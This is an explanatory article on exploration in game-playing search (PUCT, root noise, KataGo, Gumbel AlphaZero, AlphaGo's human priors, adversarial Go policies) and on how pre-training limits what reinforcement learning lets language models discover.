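| Constant c | Wait for a prior of 0.01 | Wait for a prior of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 visits | 1,000,000 visits |
| 5 | 54 | 48,000 |
| 25 | 42 | 7,500 |
| No limit | 40 | 4,000 |

In the last row, the average results no longer affect the search, which allocates visits in proportion to the priors. A move 4,000 times less likely than the favourite gets its first visit only after the favourite has had about 4,000, and no choice of constant can reduce that number. Scaling up the bonus can make Go programs explore more, as the LessWrong post correctly said, but the extra visits go mostly to moves the prior already favours.

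Too large a constant also wastes visits on moves the search has already found to be bad. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026), which uses PUCT to choose machine-learning algorithms and their settings, tested several values of the constant on ten datasets. Intermediate values generally worked well, while small ones made the search settle too early and large ones slowed its refinement of good options.

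PUCT is thus a directed method, since it tracks what it has tried, but it inherits the prior's bias. This bias helps when the prior is good. AlphaGo's Elo rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077 when Silver and colleagues replaced its policy network with a much simpler model of human moves. On this scale, a player rated 230 points higher than their opponent wins about 79% of games. *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) compared PUCT with random selection in a search for distinct high-reward solutions. PUCT visited 20,816 states to find 16 of them, while random selection visited 30,754. However, random selection is a weak baseline, and neither experiment shows how many good moves the search missed because their priors were too low.

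### Noise at the root

AlphaGo Zero learns from its own searches, so a missed move can stay missed. If the search never visits a move, the network learns to give it a probability of zero, and the next search is even less likely to try it. To break this loop, AlphaGo Zero changes the priors at the root of each self-play search:

P = 0.75 × network's probability + 0.25 × noise

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total of 1 at random among the legal moves. Its parameter controls how even the shares are. At 1, every possible division is equally likely, and larger values tend to make the shares more even. AlphaGo Zero uses 0.03, which gives most of the noise to a few moves.

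An empty board has 361 points, so dividing the noise evenly would give each move 0.28%. With a parameter of 0.03, about seven moves on average receive at least 4% each, and together they receive about two-thirds of the noise. More than half of the moves receive less than a billionth.

In the earlier example, the favourite's prior falls from 0.4 to 0.3 if it receives almost no noise itself. What happens to the move with a prior of 0.0001 depends on the draw:

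| Share of the noise | Prior after mixing | Wait for the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.000075 | 79,000 visits |
| 0.28% (even division) | 0.00077 | 1,350 |
| 4% | 0.010 | 42 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 15 |

In most searches, the noise delays this move's first visit, because the move loses a quarter of its small prior and gets nothing back. But it has about a 2% chance of receiving at least 4% of the noise, and then the search visits it almost at once. The noise is drawn again for every search, so in a batch of 25,000 self-play games, each possible first move gets such a boost about 500 times.

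If the noise were divided evenly, the move would get its first visit after about 1,350 simulations, too late for a second in a search of 1,600. Dividing it unevenly lets each search test a few random moves properly and leaves the others for another game. Silver and colleagues say the noise ensures that "all moves may be tried", while the search can still overrule the bad ones.

However, the noise changes the priors only for the first move of each simulation, and later positions keep the network's own priors. If a move with a low prior works only because of a follow-up that also has a low prior, the search may try the first move but miss the follow-up, and so give the first move too low a value.

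### KataGo's forced visits

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a version of this problem in KataGo, Wu's open-source program that learns Go in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. When noise led the search to try a good move, the network's first evaluation of that move could be too low, and the search then dropped it before its strength became clear.

The formula shows how quickly this happens. Suppose noise has raised a move's prior to 0.01, the favourite's prior is 0.3 and c = 5, as above. If the move's first visit returns −0.3, it gets a second visit only after about 360 simulations.

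KataGo therefore gives each root move that has had one visit at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's prior after noise and N is the number of simulations so far. For a prior of 0.01, this forces a second visit after 50 simulations, a third after 200 and a sixth after 1,250. Wu found that the forced visits rarely use more than a few percent of the simulations.

The network learns to match the visit counts, and most noise moves are bad, so training on forced visits would teach it to recommend bad moves. KataGo therefore removes these visits from the training data unless the move turned out well. For every move except the most-visited one, it subtracts up to the number of forced visits, stopping before the move's PUCT sum would reach that of the most-visited move. It then deletes any move left with a single visit.

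KataGo also raises the softmax temperature of the priors at the root to 1.03, an idea Wu took from another reimplementation, SAI, to make training more stable. A single application has little effect, making a move with a probability of 0.0001 about 27% more likely relative to a move with a probability of 0.4. But the network learns from the search results and the search uses the network's priors, so even a small reduction in overconfidence can add up over many rounds.

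Wu measured the effect of his changes by repeating about two days of training with various components removed. Without forced visits and the matching clean-up of the training data, KataGo reached 1,276 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full version. At that gap, the full version would win about 58% of games between the two. The reduced version needed about 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same strength. The removal made little difference early on and more later, so longer training might have widened the gap. Wu removed the two techniques together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. He reports no such test for the temperature.

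### The search as a compromise with the prior

PUCT's designers seem to have arrived at the formula by trial and error, but it turns out to approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the shares of visits come close to the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of moves drawn from y. The second penalizes y for differing from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's weight λ is roughly c/√N, so the prior has less influence as the search continues.

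Frankston and Howard give a simple account of the solution. PUCT always visits the move with the highest sum, and each visit reduces that move's bonus. Over time the sums approach a common level u. If they were exactly equal, the visit shares would be

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

with u chosen so that the shares add up to 1. When all the values are equal, the shares are simply the priors.

Suppose noise has raised a good move's prior to 0.01. The move has a value of 0.5, every other move has a value of 0.1, and c = 5. If the search used these exact values, the formula would give the good move about 17% of the visits after 200 simulations and about 69% after 1,600. With only 200 simulations, most visits would still go to worse moves because of the prior. The network then trains on the visit shares, so with 1,600 simulations, one draw of noise can turn a move with a very low prior into the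 network's first choice for that position.

Grill and colleagues argue that visit counts are a poor summary of a short search. If the search finds a strong move late, the counts need many more simulations to reflect it. AlphaGo partly remedies this in matches by searching longer when the most-visited move does not have the highest average result. Counts are also coarse, because five simulations can only produce shares in steps of 20%. A move with no visits gets no improvement.

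To fix this, they calculated the solution directly from the estimated values and used it to choose moves, guide the search and train the network. They tested this on a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learns the rules of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per step and about as well with 24 or more. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training target. The remaining gain at 50 came mostly from changes inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still have few visits. They did not test the method on Go.

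### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues also replaced the noise. They wanted a guarantee that the search would choose moves at least as good, on average, as the network's own, and they showed that some common shortcuts don't provide it. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses two simulations to examine the two most likely moves sees only moves worth 0, so it earns 0. Adding Dirichlet noise changes which moves the search examines, but it doesn't provide the guarantee either.

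Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, samples m moves from the softmax without repeats. It adds Gumbel noise to each logit and keeps the m moves with the highest totals. In the example, the good move has a 49% chance of being among the first two. If the search then relies fully on its evaluations, its average reward is 0.49 instead of 0.2.

The search then divides its simulations among the chosen moves using Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations each. Every move gets about three visits in the first round, and the search drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six more visits each, then four get about 12, and the last two get about 25. The program ranks moves by the sum of the logit, the same Gumbel noise as before, and a term that increases with the estimated value.

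The guarantee follows from reusing the noise. Without the value term, the move with the highest total would be a sample from the network's policy. Because the value term increases with a move's value, adding it can only switch the choice to a move of equal or higher value. The guarantee requires correct evaluations, which real searches can't ensure.

Sequential Halving also fits the task at the root better than PUCT does. Rosin designed his rule to keep down the total loss over all pulls, which matters to a gambler who pays for each one. Simulating a bad move uses only computing time, and a Go program's search aims to improve the move it finally plays.

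Danihelka and colleagues report that their method matched the best previous results on Go, chess and Atari, and did significantly better with few simulations. They trained on 9×9 Go with as few as two simulations per move. They say ordinary AlphaZero already works well with many simulations.

The prior still determines which moves the search considers, so a move with a probability of 0.0001 will rarely be among the 16. If it is included, though, it can easily be selected. With the published settings, and 50 visits to the most-visited move, a lead of 0.1 in estimated value adds 10 to its total, while being 4,000 times less likely than the most likely move lowers the total by only 8.3.

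However, choosing the single best move can leave too little variety in self-play. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that in board games, agents using the Gumbel method benefited from sampling moves in proportion to visit counts, as AlphaGo Zero does in its openings.

Frankston and Howard's own search removes the exploration bonus. It divides the simulations at each position among the moves in proportion to their priors, rounding at random, then calculates the compromise policy from the values it finds. Because the allocation doesn't depend on earlier results, the program can evaluate large batches of positions at once. When searching from a single position, it was often more than 40 times faster than ordinary search. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, it trained networks of similar quality in about a third of the time. The result may not carry over to Go, which has far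 more moves. The random rounding still lets the search try unlikely moves. In a search of 1,600 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.0001 is visited about 16% of the time, while PUCT without noise would never visit it in the example above.

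## Human game records and the search of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo took its priors from a network trained on human games, so moves that people rarely play started with a small exploration bonus. This is the bias toward pre-training data in the LessWrong post's third claim. Human games made AlphaGo stronger. It is harder to tell whether they also kept its search from finding better moves, because AlphaGo Zero differed from its human-trained opponents in several ways.

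### What AlphaGo took from human games

The policy network learned from a collection of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the online server KGS. The players, ranked 6 to 9 dan, were mostly strong amateurs. Silver and colleagues set aside a million of the positions for testing. The network that AlphaGo used in matches picked the human player's move in 55.4% of these.

The rollout policy learned from another 8 million human positions. Human games also affected the value network, but less directly. To make one training position, the human-trained network played a game up to a random point, the program made one legal move at random, and the self-play network finished the game. The value network then learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. Its training positions therefore resembled human games with one random move added. Silver and colleagues started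 the games in this noisier way to make the positions more diverse.

### The value of a good model of human moves

The simpler prior that cost AlphaGo 813 Elo was based on small patterns of stones. The loss was also large when the program evaluated positions in only one of its two ways:

| Method of evaluating positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo with the pattern-based prior | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
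| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 | 959 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 | 522 |

However, the simpler prior closely resembles the rollout policy, which also learned from human games and predicts only 24.2% of human moves. The experiment therefore compares a good model of human play with a crude one, and doesn't show how well AlphaGo would have played without learning from human games.

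Another test varied the model's quality but not its speed. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same size on only 4 of the usual 48 layers of information about the board. It predicted 47.6% of human moves, and AlphaGo using this network won 15% of its games against the match version.

A more accurate network can make AlphaGo play worse if it is slow. Averaging a larger network's output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy to 57.0%, and without search it beat the match network in 69% of games. But each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, and when AlphaGo used it with search, it won only 5% of games against the version with the match network.

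### Why the weaker network guided the search better

The self-play network played about 1.28 million games in one day of training. Without search, it beat the network trained on human games more than 80% of the time. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used that weaker network's move probabilities as priors.

Silver and colleagues guess that the human-trained network worked better in AlphaGo's search because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. For example, suppose the human-trained network gives two good moves probabilities of 50% and 40%, and self-play changes these to 99% and 0.5%. If the first move is slightly better, the self-play network will win more games without search. But if the second is better in this position, the search has to try it to discover that. With the exploration constant at 5 and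 an average result of 0.1 for the first move, the search tries the second move on its second simulation under the human-trained priors. Under the self-play priors, it visits the first move about 260 times before trying the second.

The team did not test this explanation. They don't report win rates for the two sets of priors or measure how varied each network's moves were. They also don't report trying the self-play network at a higher temperature, which would have been an easy way to check whether overconfidence was the problem. Another possibility is that the self-play network learned moves that suit a player who can't look ahead, since it trained without search.

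In AlphaGo, a value network trained on games played by the stronger self-play network worked better than one trained on games played by the network trained on human games. A value network has to predict the outcome under good play, while a prior only has to include the good moves among those the search tries early.

AlphaGo Zero later showed that self-play can produce good priors. It learned from the share of search visits each move received, which can stay spread over several moves, whereas AlphaGo's self-play stage reinforced the single move played at each turn of a won game. This difference may affect the quality of the priors more than whether the games came from humans or machines, but no published experiment separates the two effects.

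### AlphaGo Zero against an imitator of the same design

To compare self-play with human data more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on the KGS games. They then tested both networks on games between professionals:

| | Human-trained network | AlphaGo Zero after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

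The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but was worse at predicting who would win. (Silver and colleagues write at one point that it predicted winners better, but their own table shows the reverse.) The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

This shows the limits of imitation, but not whether human games narrow later exploration. The network trained on human games had no further training through self-play, so it had no chance to discover anything the human players didn't know. A fairer test would give the same self-play training to two otherwise identical programs, one starting from a network trained on human games and the other from random weights. The AlphaGo Zero paper includes no such test.

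Silver and colleagues tracked when several professional joseki, which are standard sequences of corner moves, first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. They also tracked which joseki the program preferred at each stage of training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played a sequence that professionals also use, in which a player invades the corner at the 3-3 point. It later preferred a previously unknown variation of this sequence.

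AlphaGo Zero thus rediscovered much of human play before departing from it. The larger version, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of professional moves, slightly more than the three-day version. Human habits were evidently a useful guide to good moves in many positions, although human players missed some.

Starting from scratch also meant that AlphaGo Zero learned some basic tactics only late in training. One was the ladder, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that a ladder works only if the attacker finds the right move at every step, so a player who still makes many random moves will rarely complete one. AlphaGo had less to discover about ladders because its designers computed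 their outcomes and gave them to the network as an input.

### The matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee was the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues measured the design's effect separately by training different networks on the same self-play games and pairing each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Residual connections, which let information skip past layers, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

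A program with a 1,200-point advantage would be expected to win about 99.9% of its games, and so to win all 100 games of a match about nine times in ten. The improved design alone could explain a 100–0 result, so the score is little evidence about the effect of human data.

AlphaGo Master used the same type of network, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days beat Master by 89 games to 11, which looks like evidence that human games had held Master back.

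Master also used handcrafted input features and rollouts, either of which might have helped or hurt it. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days with a network twice as deep as in its first run, but the paper doesn't give Master's training time or exact network size. The result shows that a program can surpass Master without human games, but not how much of the gap came from Master's initial training on them.

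We can also expect the effect of a human start to fade, because Master's network learned from its own searches and the human priors directly affected only its first games. After that, the human bias could persist mainly in moves that the search never visited. In the original AlphaGo, by contrast, the human priors guided every search.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, recalls the move in *From games to biology and beyond* and presents it as evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitating human experts.

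*AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's online account of the project, gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" but doesn't explain the calculation. The figure probably came from the policy network trained on human games, in which case it estimates how likely a strong human player was to choose the move.

A prior of 0.0001 delays a move but doesn't exclude it. In the earlier example, where the favourite has a prior of 0.4 and an average result of 0.1, the search first tries such a move after about 48,000 visits. If it then finds an average result of 0.5, the move's sum is about 0.56 and the favourite's about 0.11, so the search keeps returning to the new move. After another 48,000 visits or so, the new move has the most visits and AlphaGo plays it.

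AlphaGo had enough computing power for searches of this size. Its rollouts ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, and the distributed version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had 1,202 processors. The match program also kept the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next and continued searching while its opponent thought.

The number of simulations before the search first visits the move also depends on AlphaGo's temperature parameter of 0.67, and it is unclear whether this flattened or sharpened the priors. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 is the network's probability before the temperature was applied, the most likely move has 40%, and the rest is spread over about fifty other moves. The move would then get its first visit after about 1,000 simulations if the parameter flattened the priors, but only after tens of millions if it sharpened them. This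 makes flattening somewhat more plausible, though AlphaGo Lee may have used a different setting.

The search also had to give the move a high value. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post, argues that this value must have come from the value network, which was trained on self-play, since the rollout policy had learned from human games. This is likely but doesn't strictly follow. A rollout starts after the move has been played, so a policy that plays like a human may win from there even if it couldn't have found the move.

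The post also points out that AlphaGo might never have discovered the move's value if self-play had not explored similar moves. In the published training method, AlphaGo played a random move before each position used to train the value network, which would have helped with this. AlphaGo Lee's value network was instead trained on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, and Silver and colleagues don't say whether they kept the random moves.

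Move 37 shows that AlphaGo's search could overcome a strong human bias, but not how often it failed to, because nobody notices a brilliant move that a program never examines. Google DeepMind gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win. The search also uses priors for the opponent's replies, so it can miss a reply with a low prior and make the program overestimate its chances. The company doesn't say in its account whether this happened to AlphaGo.

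### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A program trained without human data is still biased in what it learns, because it trains on positions from games against itself. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, studied this problem in AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learns chess and shogi. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts every training game from the opening position and randomises its choice of move only early on.

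Their alternative, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many of its games from these. They trained Go-Exploit and AlphaZero on Connect Four and 9×9 Go, with 30 runs for each version. In Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75–80% of their games against AlphaZero earlier in training and 64–67% at the last checkpoint.

Go-Exploit also evaluated positions more accurately than AlphaZero. Trudeau and Bowling had the trained programs play games from the normal opening, then compared their predictions with the results. In Go, AlphaZero's squared error on the positions it played through was 0.293, compared with 0.214–0.241 for Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit's more varied training therefore helped even in the kind of games AlphaZero had trained on.

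Besides varying the starting positions, Go-Exploit got about twice as many independent results from the same number of training positions, because games that start in the middle are shorter. Its advantage over AlphaZero was larger in Go than in Connect Four, even though AlphaZero's positions were already spread fairly evenly over the stages of the game in Go, while in Connect Four their variety fell sharply after the randomised opening. This suggests that the extra results mattered too, perhaps more than the better coverage.

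KataGo is a more dramatic example of what self-play can miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading the game into positions where a large ring of KataGo's stones is close to capture, which KataGo badly misjudges.

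More search helped little. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games. Search can correct a poor prior if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. In these games the network also misjudged the later positions, so searching further did not correct the mistake until it was too late.

Large rings of this kind rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so its network has trained on few of them. Noise at the root doesn't solve the problem, because it affects one move at a time and a ring takes many moves by both players to build. Self-play also doesn't steer games toward these positions, because both sides have the same blind spot.

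Human games would probably not have filled this gap. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that the positions are also rare in games between people, and that other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art, have a similar weakness. But a human who meets such a ring can work out what is happening, so Wang and colleagues' opponent exposes a failure to generalise as much as a failure to explore.

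Adding the missing positions to KataGo's training has only partly helped. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained opponent won 65% of its games against KataGo's network from December 2023, which had already trained on such positions. KataGo's developer added more examples in February 2024, but another retrained opponent still beat the network released in May. Training on some of the many kinds of ring doesn't protect against all the others. The network's design isn't the root cause either, since *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program of top professional strength that has the same weakness but is built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

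### AlphaStar's use of human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, relied heavily on human data, though AlphaGo Zero's success might suggest that it didn't need to. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game lasts thousands of steps, and much of what the opponent does is hidden.

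They illustrate the difficulty with a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft could be a better strategy, but using aircraft badly is worse than continuing with ground units, so the first attempts will lower the program's results. To discover the strategy, the program would have to build aircraft and learn to use them well, which requires a precise sequence of actions that random exploration is extremely unlikely to produce.

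AlphaStar therefore starts from a network trained to imitate human players. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages it from departing from that network's probabilities. In some games it also receives a summary of the strategy in a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and earns a reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these additions in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and a limited amount of training:

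| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" bot is rated 418, so the program without human data would be expected to lose about 80% of its games against the very easy bot.

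Reinforcement learning that started from human games gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding a KL penalty, which kept human play as a guide throughout training, gained another 380, so most of the benefit from reinforcement learning came only with the penalty. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) quotes the AlphaStar team, who used the penalty to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". The penalty can increase exploration in this case because human players use many strategies and reinforcement learning would otherwise settle on a few.

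AlphaGo's designers made a similar guess when they kept the human-trained priors. AlphaGo's search formula also works much like a KL penalty, but its pull toward the prior weakens as each search proceeds, whereas AlphaStar's penalty applies throughout training.

The ablation doesn't rule out learning StarCraft II from scratch through self-play, since longer training or better exploration might have raised the first score. Vinyals and colleagues also wanted AlphaStar to hold up against likely human strategies, and human data would help with that even if exploration were easy.

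AlphaGo Zero could simulate the consequences of each legal move exactly and train its network on the better moves its search found. AlphaStar had no tree search, learned mainly from the results of games, and faced far more choices at each step. No published experiment shows which of these differences made human data so valuable in StarCraft II.

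## How pre-training data shapes what a language model tries

A language model starts reinforcement learning with probabilities it learned mostly from human text. It can earn rewards only for answers it writes, so it seldom earns any for answers that pre-training left very unlikely. Researchers disagree about how much this limits a model. In their experiments, reinforcement learning makes models stop finding some solutions and start finding others, and the balance depends partly on what the model had already learned.

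### From rare to rarely rewarded

Applied to language models, the argument behind the LessWrong post's third claim is short:

1. Reinforcement learning collects rewards only for answers that the model samples.
2. The model samples answers according to its own probabilities.
3. Those probabilities start out as pre-training left them.
4. Training therefore seldom rewards answers that were rare after pre-training.

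GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from. Suppose a model could solve a problem by two methods, and uses the first in 10% of its answers and the second in 0.1%. In a group of eight answers, the first method appears at least once 57% of the time, and the second 0.8%. Making the first method more likely also tends to make the second less likely.

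Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that most answers very different from those the base model usually gives are nonsense. Training penalizes them, which pushes the model back toward its usual answers.

The first premise is true of rewards, but training also changes the probability of answers that were not rewarded. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer can make similar ones more likely, including some the model has never written. Penalizing a wrong answer also leaves more probability for the others. If a wrong answer falls from 60% to 20% and the rest keep their proportions, every other answer becomes twice as likely.

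Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both effects in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*. They had Qwen3 models answer maths problems, then updated the models on their answers with the problems removed from the input. For about 150 steps the models improved as much as with ordinary training, and then their performance collapsed. The team also tried a version that only made wrong answers less likely. After 20 steps, a model with 4 billion parameters reflected on its own reasoning 6.5 times as often as before, although training had not rewarded reflection. Switching to ordinary reinforcement learning after this phase gave an average accuracy of 57.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for GRPO alone.

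Such side effects help most when the model is already fairly likely to give the answer or one similar to it, because doubling a probability of one in a million only raises it to two in a million.

### Why training does not start from random text

AlphaGo Zero began with random play, but a language model that began with random text would learn almost nothing. Even a random game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero got a usable result from its first game. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 20-token answer at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. If a billion billion other wordings were also correct, the chance of producing one of them would still be about 1 in 10⁷⁶.

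In slides for a talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues put the size of the action space at about 10⁷⁶⁸ for Go and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for language models. The second figure corresponds to answers of roughly 2,100 tokens. Even Go's action space is too large to enumerate, so the difference in size matters less than the fact that random play earns rewards and random text doesn't.

Jiang cites a theorem that the number of attempts needed to learn from scratch grows at least in proportion to the number of situations times the number of actions, and with the square of the number of steps. In text, every possible beginning of an answer is a separate situation. The theorem describes a learner that can't apply what it learned in one situation to another. Neural networks can, so they do better, but they still need a first success to generalise from.

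A little pre-training is enough to supply these first successes. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved copies during training. After 4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the full run, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning from that point raised this to about 18%. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time, which is often enough for the model to learn from.

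Jiang uses the same idea to explain distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. Small models can learn to reason this way, so their size doesn't prevent it. Jiang argues that they rarely find good answers on their own, and that distillation gives them the benefit of the exploration that pre-training made possible for the larger model.

### The KL penalty and a one-in-a-million answer

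Many training methods also tie the model to its starting point with a KL penalty. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (usually a copy from before reinforcement learning), and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second part is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

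The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever its reward. Any other answer can become likely if β is small enough. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0:

| β | Multiplier exp(1/β) | Answer's share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
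| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 1.1 million | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare answer into nearly the only one the model gives. But the formula describes where training would end if every answer's reward were known. In practice, the model has to write the answer before training can reward it, and there is only a 1.6% chance that it appears in 16,000 samples. For a 50% chance, the model would need about 693,000 samples, or 43,000 groups of 16 answers to the same question.

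Dropping the penalty therefore doesn't remove the bias. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training algorithms, and still found little sign of new abilities. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, the model did about as well on single attempts but much worse with 128 attempts at each problem. The penalty didn't preserve variety in this case, although AlphaStar's designers intended theirs to do so.

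### Coverage and the cost of finding good answers

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the long wait for a rare answer. They describe how well the reference model covers good answers with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over all questions and answers

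In the example with β = 0.05, the coefficient is about a million, which is also the average number of samples needed to find the answer. At β = 0.1, the coefficient is only about 22,000. The answer is just as hard to find, but missing it matters little because the best policy would rarely use it.

Foster and colleagues count separately how many answers an algorithm samples and how many it submits for scoring. They prove that in the worst case, the number of samples must grow with C_cov, up to a ceiling that rises as β falls. An algorithm can avoid this only by getting scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

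The proof uses a problem in which one good answer is hidden among many. An algorithm can sample from the reference model until it finds the answer, which takes about C_cov attempts. It can also adjust the model and sample from the adjusted version, but this helps only if the adjustment points almost exactly toward the answer. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters.

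An algorithm can need far fewer scores than samples. Foster and colleagues describe one that first draws many pairs of answers from the reference model, then obtains scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. The number of scores then depends on how many features distinguish the answers, not on C_cov. Simpler methods score every sampled answer, so poor coverage increases both the computing time and the number of scores they need.

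Exploring one step at a time can also reduce the number of samples. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It gets the whole solution right in about one attempt in a million. If something could confirm each step before the model continued, the model would need about 40 single-step attempts. Foster and colleagues prove an improvement of this kind, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy.

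The theory covers a simplified model, similar to a network in which training changes only the last layer. Its worst case is also severe, because no other answer gives a useful hint about the hidden one. Real problems often have easier versions and partial solutions, so only experiments can show how much a model's starting probabilities limit it.

### Base models overtake trained ones

Most of these experiments use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw more than k answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimate for n answers of which c are correct:

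1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The estimate is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n sampled answers include a correct one. With 2 correct answers among 256, the estimate for k = 64 is 44%.

When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k even if it solves each problem only rarely. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises this rate to 80% on nine of them but lowers it to zero on the tenth. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

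Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

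The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems with eight answers per problem, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
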